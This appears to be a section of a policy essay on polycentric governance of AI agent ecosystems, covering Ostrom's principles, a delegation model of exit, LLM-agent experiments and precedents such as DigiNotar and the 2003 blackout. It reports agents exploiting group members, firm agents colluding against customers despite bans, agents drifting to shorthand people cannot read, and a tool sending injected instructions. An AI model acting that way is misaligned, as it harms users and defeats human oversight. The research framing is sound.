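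**Clear boundaries.** In a lasting commons, people know where the resource ends and who may use it. Farmers on a canal can see whose fields it waters. On the web, one owner can create many identities that vouch for one another, known as a Sybil attack, until a merchant's software gives the buyer a high reputation. One response is to draw the boundary around owners instead of agents. If each person can hold only one root credential, a reputation system can ignore endorsements that come from the same owner. But Reid and colleagues point out that checking that each person has only one credential usually depends on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and is hard to scale. Even a voluntary scheme would thus depend on governments and large companies to establish who is a distinct person. Another response is to draw the boundary around a venue, such as a group of merchants that deal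 only with members' agents. This can work for the members but doesn't help anyone else.

**Rules that fit local conditions, made by the people they affect.** Software may make it easier to fit rules to local conditions. A fisher can't learn new rules at every bay, but an agent could read one marketplace's cancellation terms for concert tickets and another's for washing machines within a second, if both publish them in a form it can process. Giving the people affected a part in making the rules is harder. The family has no say in the terms of a payment network or the design of a protocol, and is unlikely to want to attend meetings about them. Consumer groups could represent it, though large companies can send more staff to standards bodies. Agents could also take part on their owners' behalf, but every vote would then need a safeguard against one owner voting through many agents.

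**Monitoring by participants.** Monitors in long-lived commons are users or answer to users. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, more monitoring was associated with denser forest, even after the researchers allowed for how organised the groups were and how much they depended on the forest. Owners of AI agents can't see each other's transactions the way villagers can see a freshly cut stump, and no person could follow those transactions at the speed of software. Defenders of polycentric governance can answer that software can monitor cheaply and continuously, so each owner could log its own agent's dealings and pool records of the suspicious ones. But Reid and colleagues cite evidence that language models give praise too much weight and criticism too little when they summarise reports about others, so agents' pooled reports may be too reassuring. Agents may also drift from plain language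 towards shorthand that suits them better but that people can't read. An owner could require a readable explanation of each message, but that explanation might not match the agent's reasoning.

**Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a mild penalty, and repeated offences bring harsher ones. This tolerates honest mistakes, but it depends on offenders keeping the same identity. Suppose a cheat makes $30 before a reputation system flags an identity, and a new identity costs $1. The cheat clears $29 each time and only ever faces the first-offence penalty. A $50 deposit, forfeited on expulsion, would make this unprofitable, but an honest family would also have to find $50 before buying its washing machine. A marketplace could instead limit new agents to small purchases and raise the limit as they build up a record. This is a sensible adaptation because it limits the damage before the first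 offence, which is necessary when an agent can repeat an error thousands of times before anybody sends a warning.

**Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Users of a commons need a quick, local way to settle disputes. Card payments already have chargebacks, and marketplaces have complaints teams. Outside those systems, a dispute over $20 between people in different countries is rarely worth a lawyer's fee. If agents made a million purchases a day, one in a thousand led to a dispute and each dispute took half an hour to decide, about 63 people working eight-hour days could hear them all. Automated decisions with a right of appeal to a person would require fewer people. Getting strangers to accept the decisions is harder than hearing the disputes, and requires either money held in escrow or a court willing to enforce the award.

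**The right to organise.** Governments must at least accept that users may make their own rules. For agents, the greater danger is that competition law will prohibit self-government unintentionally, rather than that a state will forbid it deliberately. A legislature could conditionally exempt rival marketplaces that halt trading together to contain a fault. A central authority would then be making the polycentric arrangement possible, which is consistent with the Ostroms' account.

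**Nesting.** When a resource belongs to a larger system, successful users organise in layers. For example, a village manages its own ditch, and a federation of villages manages the river. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* equates this principle with polycentricity and presents it as the way to scale a local commons into an ecosystem. Agents are already governed by some layers, from a merchant's own rules up through those of its marketplace and payment network to national law. But no layer covers all the users of a global tool, and the people who run the existing layers barely communicate with each other.

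*Governance by Design* audited OpenClaw's ecosystem by asking the same four questions about each of 16 areas of governance. Nine areas had technical infrastructure, and three had mechanisms that actually operated. None had formal coordination with another area, and none rested on codified principles. The registry of skills, for example, scanned uploads for malware and could automatically hide suspect ones, but the audit found no public evidence of any body to interpret rules or settle disputes. Overall, only 12 of the 64 answers were positive. Stricter scoring lowered the total to 11, and more generous scoring raised it to 19.

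The audit counted only documented, formal mechanisms as of March 2026, when the ecosystem was a few months old, so it probably missed informal cooperation between developers. Its 16 areas come from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and some, such as "kinship and socialization", are odd requirements for software. The lack of coordination still matters, because coordination is what distinguishes a polycentric system from a set of separate projects.

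Identities that are easy to create weaken polycentric governance most, because boundaries, sanctions and honest reporting all depend on knowing who each participant is. The main effect of machine speed is that limits must be in place before an offence. Global reach is the hardest problem to solve by technical means, because solving it takes cooperation between states.

### What polycentric proposals for agents contain

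The proposals disagree about whether people or agents should make the rules. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, describe current AI governance as a weak patchwork that is already polycentric. They want to spread authority across many centres and give people a larger part in each. People would lead audits, and would define and record every agent's objectives so that investigators could trace an action back to somebody. Communities and public bodies would try out agents in local sandboxes (controlled trial environments), with constant documentation and supervision. Their example is GovAI, a platform where Australian public servants experiment with AI tools.

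Almeida and colleagues warn mainly against adding ever more software to control software, until people have no room left to decide anything. The warning is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with their own observation that machines make decisions far faster than people can oversee. Local sandboxes would help fit rules to circumstances and involve those affected, but they would not stop a faulty tool that reaches dozens of firms in an afternoon. Almeida and colleagues do leave a place for automated systems alongside national laws and professional standards, but they don't say which of these should act in an emergency.

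In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang instead let agents propose, debate and vote on operating rules, which are written as smart contracts, programs that execute automatically on a public blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work within those rules. People judge what happened, and penalties reach human owners because the system ties every agent to one. Agents put down deposits and build reputations, and an automatic freeze can halt suspicious work before anyone has looked at it. The design is meant to provide boundaries, monitoring, sanctions and dispute resolution together, and Ruan and Zhang planned a pre-registered experiment to test it with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a limited pool of resources.

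AgentCity is polycentric in some respects but not others. Vincent Ostrom counted the separation of powers as a form of polycentricity, and AgentCity separates them thoroughly. But its human founders write a constitution that no agent can change, the system supplies the "clerk" agents that register members and turn decisions into code, and everybody depends on the same infrastructure. It looks like federated governance with an elaborate internal balance of power, and it binds only those who join. Ruan and Zhang also assume that most owners are reasonable. Even if they are, the unreasonable minority could run most of the agents.

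Other proposals describe shared services that could work under many authorities. Identity standards are the most advanced of these, and they let an agent present a signed credential that any participant can check. According to Reid and colleagues, an issuer that isn't in contact with everyone who might check a credential can't reliably tell them it has been withdrawn. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which forces agents that run for months to keep renewing them.

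Incident sharing would let firms learn from one another's failures even without a common identity system. In the washing-machine purchase, an office whose assistant received strange instructions from a tool could publish the tool's name and version, and other firms could disconnect it before their own agents followed the instructions. But the reporting firm would be embarrassed while its competitors got most of the benefit, so incident sharing would probably need either confidentiality or a duty to report.

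Private certification adds another possible centre. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a business that combines certification with insurance. A firm can use a certificate to show customers that its agent has met requirements in areas such as security and reliability. The standard's publishers compare its requirements with those of other frameworks, so a firm that already follows one of them can see what else it must do. This is a modest example of separate authorities taking account of one another. But a certificate covers only one firm's agent, so an electricity supplier with a certified agent could still take part in the price cycle.

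These services would all do more to identify, admit and monitor agents than to stop a failure that is already spreading. Reid and colleagues note that the necessary mechanisms exist elsewhere. Stock exchanges can pause trading, software registries can return to earlier versions, and computer emergency teams coordinate their response to attacks. Nobody has brought the operators of agent marketplaces together to agree on when a pause in one marketplace should trigger a pause in another, or who would pay for a false alarm. They could agree on both without creating a single authority, but a pause would not stop agents that trade outside their marketplaces.

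## When the ability to leave keeps an authority accountable

If an agent can trade outside a marketplace, its owner can escape the marketplace's pauses. But the owner can also leave if the operator raises its fees or favours its own agents. The threat of leaving limits how badly the operator can treat the owner, and it is much of the appeal of having several authorities.

The economist Albert Hirschman examined such threats in a 1970 book on how firms and other organisations recover from decline. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit is usually easier for the individual, but voice helps the organisation learn what has gone wrong. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) looked back at the book and concluded that he had understated the importance of voice and had too readily treated exit as free.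 For example, a firm that has spent months teaching a specialised supplier what it needs would have to start again with another. An owner that has built its agents around one marketplace's credentials is in a similar position.

### Why each member matters less in a larger group

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models the threat of exit mathematically. For example, several small shops might all need a service to screen the tools their agents use. Each shop can pay for its own, or several can split the cost and let one of them, the centre, run it. Sharing saves money, but the centre can abuse its position, for instance by blocking a tool that a rival shop depends on. A shop that notices can leave once its commitment ends.

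| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of agents in a group, including the centre | Varies |
| κ | Fixed cost of running a group for one round, which its members split equally | 1 |
| ℓ | What each member except the centre loses per round by giving up control | 3/5 |
| d | What the centre gains, and an exploited member loses, per round | 2/5 |
| δ | Chance that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
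| L | Lock-in: the number of rounds before members can leave | 5 |
| α | Chance that an exploited member notices and leaves at the next opportunity | 1 |

An agent on its own pays κ each round. A member of a group pays its share of the cost and also loses some control. If the centre behaves well, joining is worthwhile when

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, or equivalently m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

With the values in the table, m must be at least 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the smallest attractive group has three agents. Each member of a pair would bear a cost of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, more than it would bear alone. In a group of three, each member's cost falls to about 0.93.

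The maximum size depends on the centre's temptation. If it exploits one member, it gains d in each of the L rounds before that member can leave. The game may end after any round, so later rounds count for slightly less. The expected gain is

d × (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) = 1.96.

If the member then leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1). That is an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round, so the expected loss is

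α × δ^L/(1 − δ) × κ/(m(m − 1)) = 95.1/(m(m − 1)).

In a group of seven, the loss is 95.1/42 = 2.26, so exploitation doesn't pay. In a group of eight it is only 95.1/56 = 1.70, which is less than the gain. If all 30 agents belonged to one group, the centre would lose just 0.11. In general, individual exit can deter exploitation when

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/(d(1 − δ^L)).

The right-hand side here is 48.5, so seven qualifies (7 × 6 = 42) but eight doesn't (8 × 7 = 56). Exploiting several members at once wouldn't help the centre, because each departure leaves a smaller group, and the centre loses more from the next departure.

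Groups of three to seven are therefore both attractive to members and accountable to them. Placing all 30 agents in such groups takes at least five centres, since four groups of seven hold only 28, and at most ten, since eleven groups of three would need 33 agents. The limits move when one input changes:

| Change to the example | Smallest attractive group | Largest accountable group | Centres for 30 agents |
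|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| Lock-in of 20 rounds | 3 | 3 | Exactly 10 |
| One-in-four chance of exit | 3 | 4 | 8 to 10 |
| Gain from exploitation of 1/5 | 3 | 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Loss of control of 9/10 | 10 | 7 | No number works |

A longer lock-in weakens the check because the centre can exploit a member for longer before the member can leave. With a lock-in of 20 rounds, the right-hand side of the condition falls to 11.2, just below the 12 that a group of four requires. If the chance of exit is one in four instead, it falls to 12.1, which is just enough for a group of four. The chance would be that low if only half of exploited members noticed and only half of those left.

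In the last row of the table, members value control so highly that only groups of ten or more attract them, but a centre with that many members would exploit them. The argument therefore doesn't always favour several centres, because sometimes individual exit can't make any arrangement both attractive and accountable.

The theorem identifies which arrangements could rely on individual exit alone to keep an authority accountable. It doesn't predict that agents will form them or that every larger authority will abuse its members. If no single departure would hurt an authority, members might leave together, or a court might restrain it. Firms regulated by Britain's FCA can't leave its authority without leaving the market, but they can challenge its decisions in a tribunal.

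The result also depends on what the centre loses when a member leaves. In the main example, it loses only one contribution to a fixed bill, which matters less as the group grows. A marketplace that charges each shop $50 a month loses $50 a month when one leaves, whether it has 20 shops or 20,000, so growth alone wouldn't reduce its reason to keep each shop. The example therefore fits services that firms share at cost, such as a jointly funded identity service, better than it fits commercial platforms.

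### What thirty agents did

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had language-model agents play the game with the values above. They ran five matched pairs of simulations. Each simulation had 30 agents that used GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the study's two models, and lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. In each pair, the agents started one run in a single group under a randomly chosen centre and the other run independently. Between epochs, exploited members had to leave, other members could leave, and free agents could volunteer to become centres. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation.

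The researchers counted an epoch as polycentric if at least two groups of three to seven agents existed at once.

| | One centre at the start | Independent agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' rounds spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of members' rounds under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
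| Centres' share of the net gains from joining groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Of the 200 epochs, 117 were polycentric, and every run included some. But no run settled into a stable division. Agents joined larger groups to save on fees, centres exploited them, the exploited members left, and new groups formed. Some groups grew to 14 members. The criterion was also loose, because an epoch counted as polycentric even if most agents were alone or in oversized groups. Agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of the size the theory recommends.

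Centres took most of the benefit. A centre's share above 100% means that the other members together did worse than if they had stayed independent. Exploitation was common even in groups of the recommended size, where Luna began exploiting at least one more member in 20.8% of its decisions, compared with 28.0% in larger groups. The difference is in the predicted direction, but under the theory, small groups should have no exploitation at all.

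Exit performed poorly even under unusually favourable conditions, in which every exploited member noticed and had to leave at the next opportunity. Outside a simulation, a shop might never find out why its screening service blocked a tool. The comparison between the two starts is less certain because it rests on five random seeds, and decisions within a run affect one another. The centres only shared a cost and never had to identify an impostor, test a tool or halt a failure, so the experiment doesn't show whether several authorities would make an ecosystem safer than one would.

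### Why replaceable members weaken the threat

The theorem assumes that nobody takes a departing member's place. In the experiment, centres could recruit new members, and agents that had left could later regain the option to return. Suppose the centre of a group of seven fills a vacancy after five rounds. Its extra cost then lasts for five rounds instead of the rest of the game, and its expected loss falls from 2.26 to 0.11, while its gain from exploitation stays at 1.96. If vacancies were filled that quickly, only the centre of a pair would be accountable, and a pair is too small to attract anyone.

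Hirschman described the same weakness in ordinary markets and called it "competition as collusive behavior". If several suppliers are equally bad, dissatisfied customers may keep switching between them. Even if the suppliers aren't conspiring, each gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and may never learn that anybody is unhappy. Similarly, five registries that all handled complaints badly could exchange members for years, and none would have a reason to improve.

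A comparison between two models suggests that replacement affects how agents reason about power. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the decisions that Luna's agents had faced after the start of each run, with the same information but without Luna's answers. The models were almost equally willing to lead. Luna volunteered in 96.5% of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2%. They differed more as centres, with Sol beginning new exploitation in 41.8% of 1,988 matched decisions and Luna in 31.8%.

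In 440 of those decisions, Sol exploited somebody and Luna didn't. Luna's written explanations for these decisions focused mainly on the higher fees it would pay after members left, while Sol's focused on the members who would stay or soon arrive. These explanations may not reveal why each model decided as it did. Sol's answers also didn't change what happened next, so the comparison doesn't show how a population of Sol agents would develop.

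Recruitment was easier because agents saw only their own treatment and exploited members couldn't warn anyone thinking of joining. A public record of complaints would make vacancies harder to fill. Incident sharing, which helps firms avoid faulty tools, could therefore also make exit a stronger threat.

### Many authorities that use the same model

When leaving is a weak threat, members may do better to stay and vote. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim, the shared-resource test in which most earlier runs ended in depletion. Candidates ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed harvesting policies, and the other agents chose between them in each cycle. Elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. Voters most often chose leaders instructed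 to maximise the group's reward.

An election holds a leader accountable only if voters sometimes choose someone else. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026) gave groups of five agents a manager who could reward and punish them, with an election every five rounds. Agents could not leave their group. Groups that used a single model kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, while groups that mixed models changed manager in 4 of 48 elections. The challengers usually split the opposing vote, so the incumbent won without majority support.

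Seyedin and colleagues conclude that governance appears to require diversity, but their data only weakly support this. If every election had a 1-in-12 chance of replacing the manager, as in the mixed groups, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no change in 27 elections. In the mixed groups' four changes, the job only moved between two models, Claude and Grok, so even these groups weren't converging on a better manager.

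A stronger reason to care about diversity is that centres that decide alike can all miss the same threat. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, in which several centres hold authority, from behavioural diversity, in which those centres decide differently when they face the same situation. An ecosystem can have the first without the second. Suppose three directories each check new tools, and each misses one malicious update in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one malicious update in a thousand. If they all rely on one model and so make the same mistakes, all three will miss one in ten, and the two extra directories will catch nothing that the first misses.

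The true figure probably lies in between, because the directories may give the model different instructions, tools and records. In the delegation experiment, Luna and Sol disagreed about whether to exploit in roughly a third of matched decisions, which shows that the choice of model matters. But the experiment didn't measure how closely centres with the same model agree, so it doesn't settle the figure. Anyone who counts independent authorities should also ask which models they use.

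### Agreements that software enforces

Exit can also weaken cooperation, because people and agents that change partners often have less reason to treat the current one well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this along with ways to sustain cooperation. It used six models and four games in which each player does better by defecting, although everyone gains if all cooperate. On the paper's scale, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

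| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game with no added rules | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past conduct | 23% to 32% |
| The same partners each round | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that make payments depend on what players do | 80% |

Contracts work by changing what each player gains. In one of the games, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects must give the other player 1.5 points. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A player facing a cooperator earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, while a player facing a defector earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

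The low score for reputation is worrying for open ecosystems, where agents constantly meet strangers and often have only a record to go on. Records that also covered the past conduct of a partner's own partners did slightly worse than simple ones. The results for contracts and mediators are encouraging but assume perfect enforcement. In an open ecosystem, agents would have to trust whoever held the money or ran the mediator. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, repeated dealing, mediation and contracts all reached at least 99%. Repeated dealing works without an enforcer, but only if the same partners keep meeting.

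Designers also can't assume that agents respond to institutions as people do. Elinor Ostrom's laboratory groups did best when they chose their own fines, but fines seem to work differently on agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the chance to punish others raised people's final contributions to a shared fund by about 12 tokens but lowered agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Small changes in the setting may matter too, since *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing only the rules of exchange shifted results about as much as large differences between model families did. Experiments with agents are therefore better evidence about those agents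 under those rules than about institutions in general.

All these games measure how well the players do, but in many markets the players can do well by harming others. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated two firms that each chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms could profit at their customers' expense by dividing the market between them. With no added rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When software monitored the market and applied penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6%. Each condition had 90 runs. The freedom to leave would not have protected the customers, because neither firm had a reason to leave.

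### Leaving for a laxer authority

In the delegation model, an agent leaves a centre that has harmed it. In assurance, the owner usually chooses the authority, but other people bear much of the risk. Suppose a tool's developer can pay $50,000 for demanding tests or $5,000 for cursory ones. The demanding tests would prevent $200,000 more in expected losses than the cursory ones, and $20,000 of those losses would fall on the developer. If the developer chooses the cursory tests, it saves $45,000 and bears an extra $20,000 in expected losses, so it gains $25,000, while the developer and everyone else together are $155,000 worse off.

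If certifiers depend on fees from developers who can go elsewhere, a strict certifier must relax its tests or lose business. The threat of exit makes an authority responsive to its members, whether they want fair or lenient treatment. A centre with six other members can't risk losing one by exploiting it, but for the same reason it can't easily expel one that behaves badly towards outsiders. A larger authority can enforce an unpopular rule because it can survive the departures.

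Political theorists have long recognised that the ability to leave can discourage good uses of authority as well as bad ones. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (first published in 1978), Hirschman (2011) recalled that Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed the ability of wealthy people to move their property abroad because it restrained arbitrary rule and taxation. He contrasted this with capital flight in his own time. A ruler who fears that money will leave may hesitate to confiscate it, but may also hesitate to tax it for a good purpose.

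One experiment came close to testing this kind of choice. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in every round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Agents using Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time, while those using o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose it 28% of the time. In an earlier study of people, 92.9% were in the group with sanctions by the final periods. The experiment with agents dates from early 2025, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

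The design also explains why so many participants accepted stricter rules. Each group shared its earnings only among its own members, so anyone who left for the group without sanctions lost the benefits of cooperation in the group with them. A developer that leaves a strict certifier may give up very little, because the people its tool harms are outside the group. None of these experiments tested whether owners would move to a lax authority when outsiders bear the harm, so that prediction rests on reasoning about incentives.

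The incentives can also favor strict certifiers. If merchants refuse agents with lax certificates, or insurers charge the owners of those agents more, developers have a reason to pay for demanding tests. Exit then helps because the people who bear the risk decide which authorities to rely on. Merchants can do this because they can check a certificate before they deal with an agent, but a seller that loses orders because of skewed rankings can't if it has never heard of the tool that produced them. To protect that seller, a legislature could set minimum requirements for all certifiers and let them compete on price, speed and any stricter tests they want to offer.

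Silent exit causes a further problem when safety is at stake. Hirschman observed that customers tend to leave when a food product's taste gets worse but to speak up when it becomes a health hazard, because a hazard concerns the public as well as the buyer. An office that quietly disconnects the faulty comparison tool protects only itself. A directory could make speaking up easier by asking for a reason whenever an agent disconnects, and by alerting other users when several owners give the same reason.

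Exit therefore suits some assurance functions better than others. An owner who dislikes one identity service or test site can safely move to another if both meet a common standard. Exit works less well for halting agents, because the owners with the most to lose from a pause have the strongest reason to leave as soon as it begins. A short lock-in keeps a central authority accountable, but it would also let these owners escape the pause. A marketplace could prevent this by letting owners leave at a month's notice while holding them to any pause already under way, and by agreeing with rival marketplaces not to admit their agents until the pause ends.

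## Precedents in web certificates, electricity grids and vulnerability records

An agreement between rival marketplaces to respect each other's pauses would be new for agents, but other industries have long governed systems whose parts have different owners. On the web, companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In the United States and Canada, many electricity companies run separate parts of a connected grid. Software makers and security researchers record the flaws they find in a shared catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme.

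These three cases can help identify which features made an arrangement work and whether agent ecosystems share them. They can't settle whether an open ecosystem needs a central authority. Each case is well documented partly because it went wrong in public and survived, and a different selection of industries might support the opposite conclusion.

| | Web certificates | North American grid | CVE programme |
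|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the parts | Dozens of certificate authorities and millions of website owners | Private, public and cooperative utilities | Software makers, researchers and others |
| Who can exclude a participant | Each browser maker, for its own users | Nobody in practice before 2007; regulators can now impose fines | The programme, which can stop an organisation from issuing numbers |
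| What is central | Minimum rules that authorities and browser makers agree together | Reliability standards and penalties | The numbering scheme and its funding |
| The failure that changed it | The break-in at DigiNotar in 2011 | The blackout of August 2003 | A contract that nearly lapsed in April 2025 |
| What remains uncovered | Dishonest websites with valid certificates | Risks that no standard yet addresses | Whether anybody repairs a recorded flaw |

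### Web certificates and the power of the browser

When a browser opens a shop's website, the shop's server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser has a list of certificate authorities it trusts, and it shows a warning unless the certificate's signature traces back to one of them.

Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any website. A shop that chooses a careful authority is still exposed to careless ones, because an impostor may get a certificate in the shop's name from any of them. If a browser trusts 50 authorities and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Adding authorities makes a system more dangerous when any one of them can let an impostor in, but safer when any one of them can raise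 an alarm, as with several directories that check the same tools.

Browsers trusted certificates issued by DigiNotar, a Dutch company. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the company and the Dutch government, traces how an intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and found that the intruder had taken over all eight servers that managed the company's certificate authorities. Most of the logs were on the same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them, so nobody could be sure that the list of false certificates was complete. Browser makers therefore had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether instead of blocking only the known false certificates.

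DigiNotar's staff discovered false certificates on 19 July, revoked the ones they knew about and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem. They had missed one that covered Google's sites, which somebody used for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The public found out on 28 August, 40 days after the company did, when a Gmail user asked on a support forum why the Chrome browser was blocking Google's website. Chrome blocked it because Google had built in an extra check for its own certificates. Most other websites had no such protection. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or the authorities.

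Google, Mozilla and Microsoft published warnings about DigiNotar on 29 August. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most of the remaining browser makers followed. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The browser makers' decision reached users worldwide through software updates, which a Dutch regulator couldn't have achieved alone. The government still struggled to end its own dependence on DigiNotar. The company's certificates for Dutch public services stayed valid until 28 September, and the tax administration kept some in use after November because it considered the remaining risk minimal.

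Engineers at Google responded by creating a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to logs that anyone can read, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these promises. The logs are structured mathematically so that others can detect whether an operator has deleted or altered an entry. An impostor can still obtain a false certificate, but has to publish it in the logs, where a shop can watch for its own name. If these logs had existed and browsers had required them, Google could have found the false certificate of 10 July within about a day.

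The logs soon revealed improper certificates from a much larger company, Symantec. In 2015 Google found one for google.com that a Symantec subsidiary had issued without permission during internal testing. An independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more in January 2017, and Google proposed that March to withdraw trust from Symantec. But Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in 2015, so removing it overnight would have caused warnings across the web. Chrome instead phased out Symantec's old certificates and stopped accepting the last of them in October 2018, by which time Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. The process took 19 months, whereas browser makers had rejected DigiNotar in about a week. Enforcers are slow to apply a sanction that would hurt millions of bystanders, and they could be just as slow to act against a very large provider of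 agents or models.

Google used a gentler method against Entrust in 2024. It cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, though nobody had broken into the company's systems. Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates but kept accepting existing ones until they expired, so Entrust lost future sales while website owners had time to switch. Mozilla took similar action, and another authority, Sectigo, bought Entrust's certificate business the following year. A marketplace could treat a careless issuer of agent credentials the same way, provided the credentials already in use weren't dangerous.

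Browser makers and certificate authorities write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the voting authorities and more than half of the voting browser makers. In 2019 every voting browser maker supported a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months, but it failed because most authorities opposed it. Apple then announced that its Safari browser would reject longer-lasting certificates from September 2020, and Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. Although the authorities had won the vote, they couldn't sell certificates that the main browsers would refuse. In 2025 the Forum voted to reduce the limit in stages to 47 days, and no authority voted against it.

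Refusing bad certificates did little for the many websites that had none. Certificates usually cost money, and somebody had to install and renew them by hand. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began to issue them free and automatically. Software on a website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value, which the software publishes on the site or in its domain-name records. If the value appears there, this shows that the requester controls the domain name, and Let's Encrypt issues a certificate valid for 90 days. The software repeats the process before the certificate expires.

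Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that the service had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019 and had more valid ones in use than all other browser-trusted authorities combined. Its success supports the case for a supplier, since Let's Encrypt could not force anyone to join. But it also depended on others. Browsers didn't yet recognise its signature at launch, so IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for it. In 2018 Chrome also began to label every unencrypted site "not secure", which gave the owners of those sites a reason to adopt encryption.

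Free certificates also helped criminals. The SSL Store, a certificate reseller that competed with Let's Encrypt, counted more than 15,000 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the website's name by March 2017, and estimated from a sample that nearly all belonged to phishing sites. Whatever the exact figures, a certificate proves only that the owner controls the name, not that the owner is honest. Let's Encrypt's popularity also made its mistakes harder to correct. In 2020 it found a fault in its checks that affected about three million certificates, which the Forum's rules required it to revoke within days. It left more than a million in place past the deadline to avoid breaking the sites that used them.

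On balance, the example of web certificates supports having several authorities rather than one. No government or international body runs the system, yet it has removed dishonest, careless and hacked participants while growing to cover most of the web. But it is poor evidence for purely voluntary governance, because the certificate authorities didn't discipline one another effectively. The rules were enforceable because a few browser makers could refuse to accept a certificate.

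### The grid before and after compulsory standards

No one on the North American electricity grid could refuse a power company the way a browser maker can refuse a certificate issuer. Electricity flows over all connected lines, so one company's failure can overload its neighbours' equipment within seconds. After a blackout in 1965, the industry set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to write common standards. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), NERC relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of its participants. By 2003, about 140 control areas balanced supply and demand within their own territories, and 18 reliability coordinators watched wider regions.

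One of NERC's standards, N−1, required operators to run the system so that it could survive the sudden loss of its most important power plant or line. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. At 3:05 p.m. on the day of the blackout, the system around Ohio met this standard and could have withstood any one of more than 800 failures.

Then FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost three major lines where it had let trees grow too close. Its alarm system had stopped working, and its operators didn't realise how far conditions had deteriorated. Another major line failed just before 4:06. Over the next six minutes the failure spread across the northeast, and the grid broke into separate electrical islands. About 50 million people lost power, some for days. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

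MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, oversaw 37 control areas but used out-of-date information for some of its monitoring. FirstEnergy hadn't signed MISO's agreement with the companies that owned the lines, so MISO lacked the authority that NERC's own policy said a coordinator should have. The investigators thought MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to act anyway. MISO and PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, had no joint procedure for a problem near their shared border. The organisations monitoring the grid had overlapping roles and incomplete information, and each saw part of the danger but couldn't combine what it knew with what the others knew.

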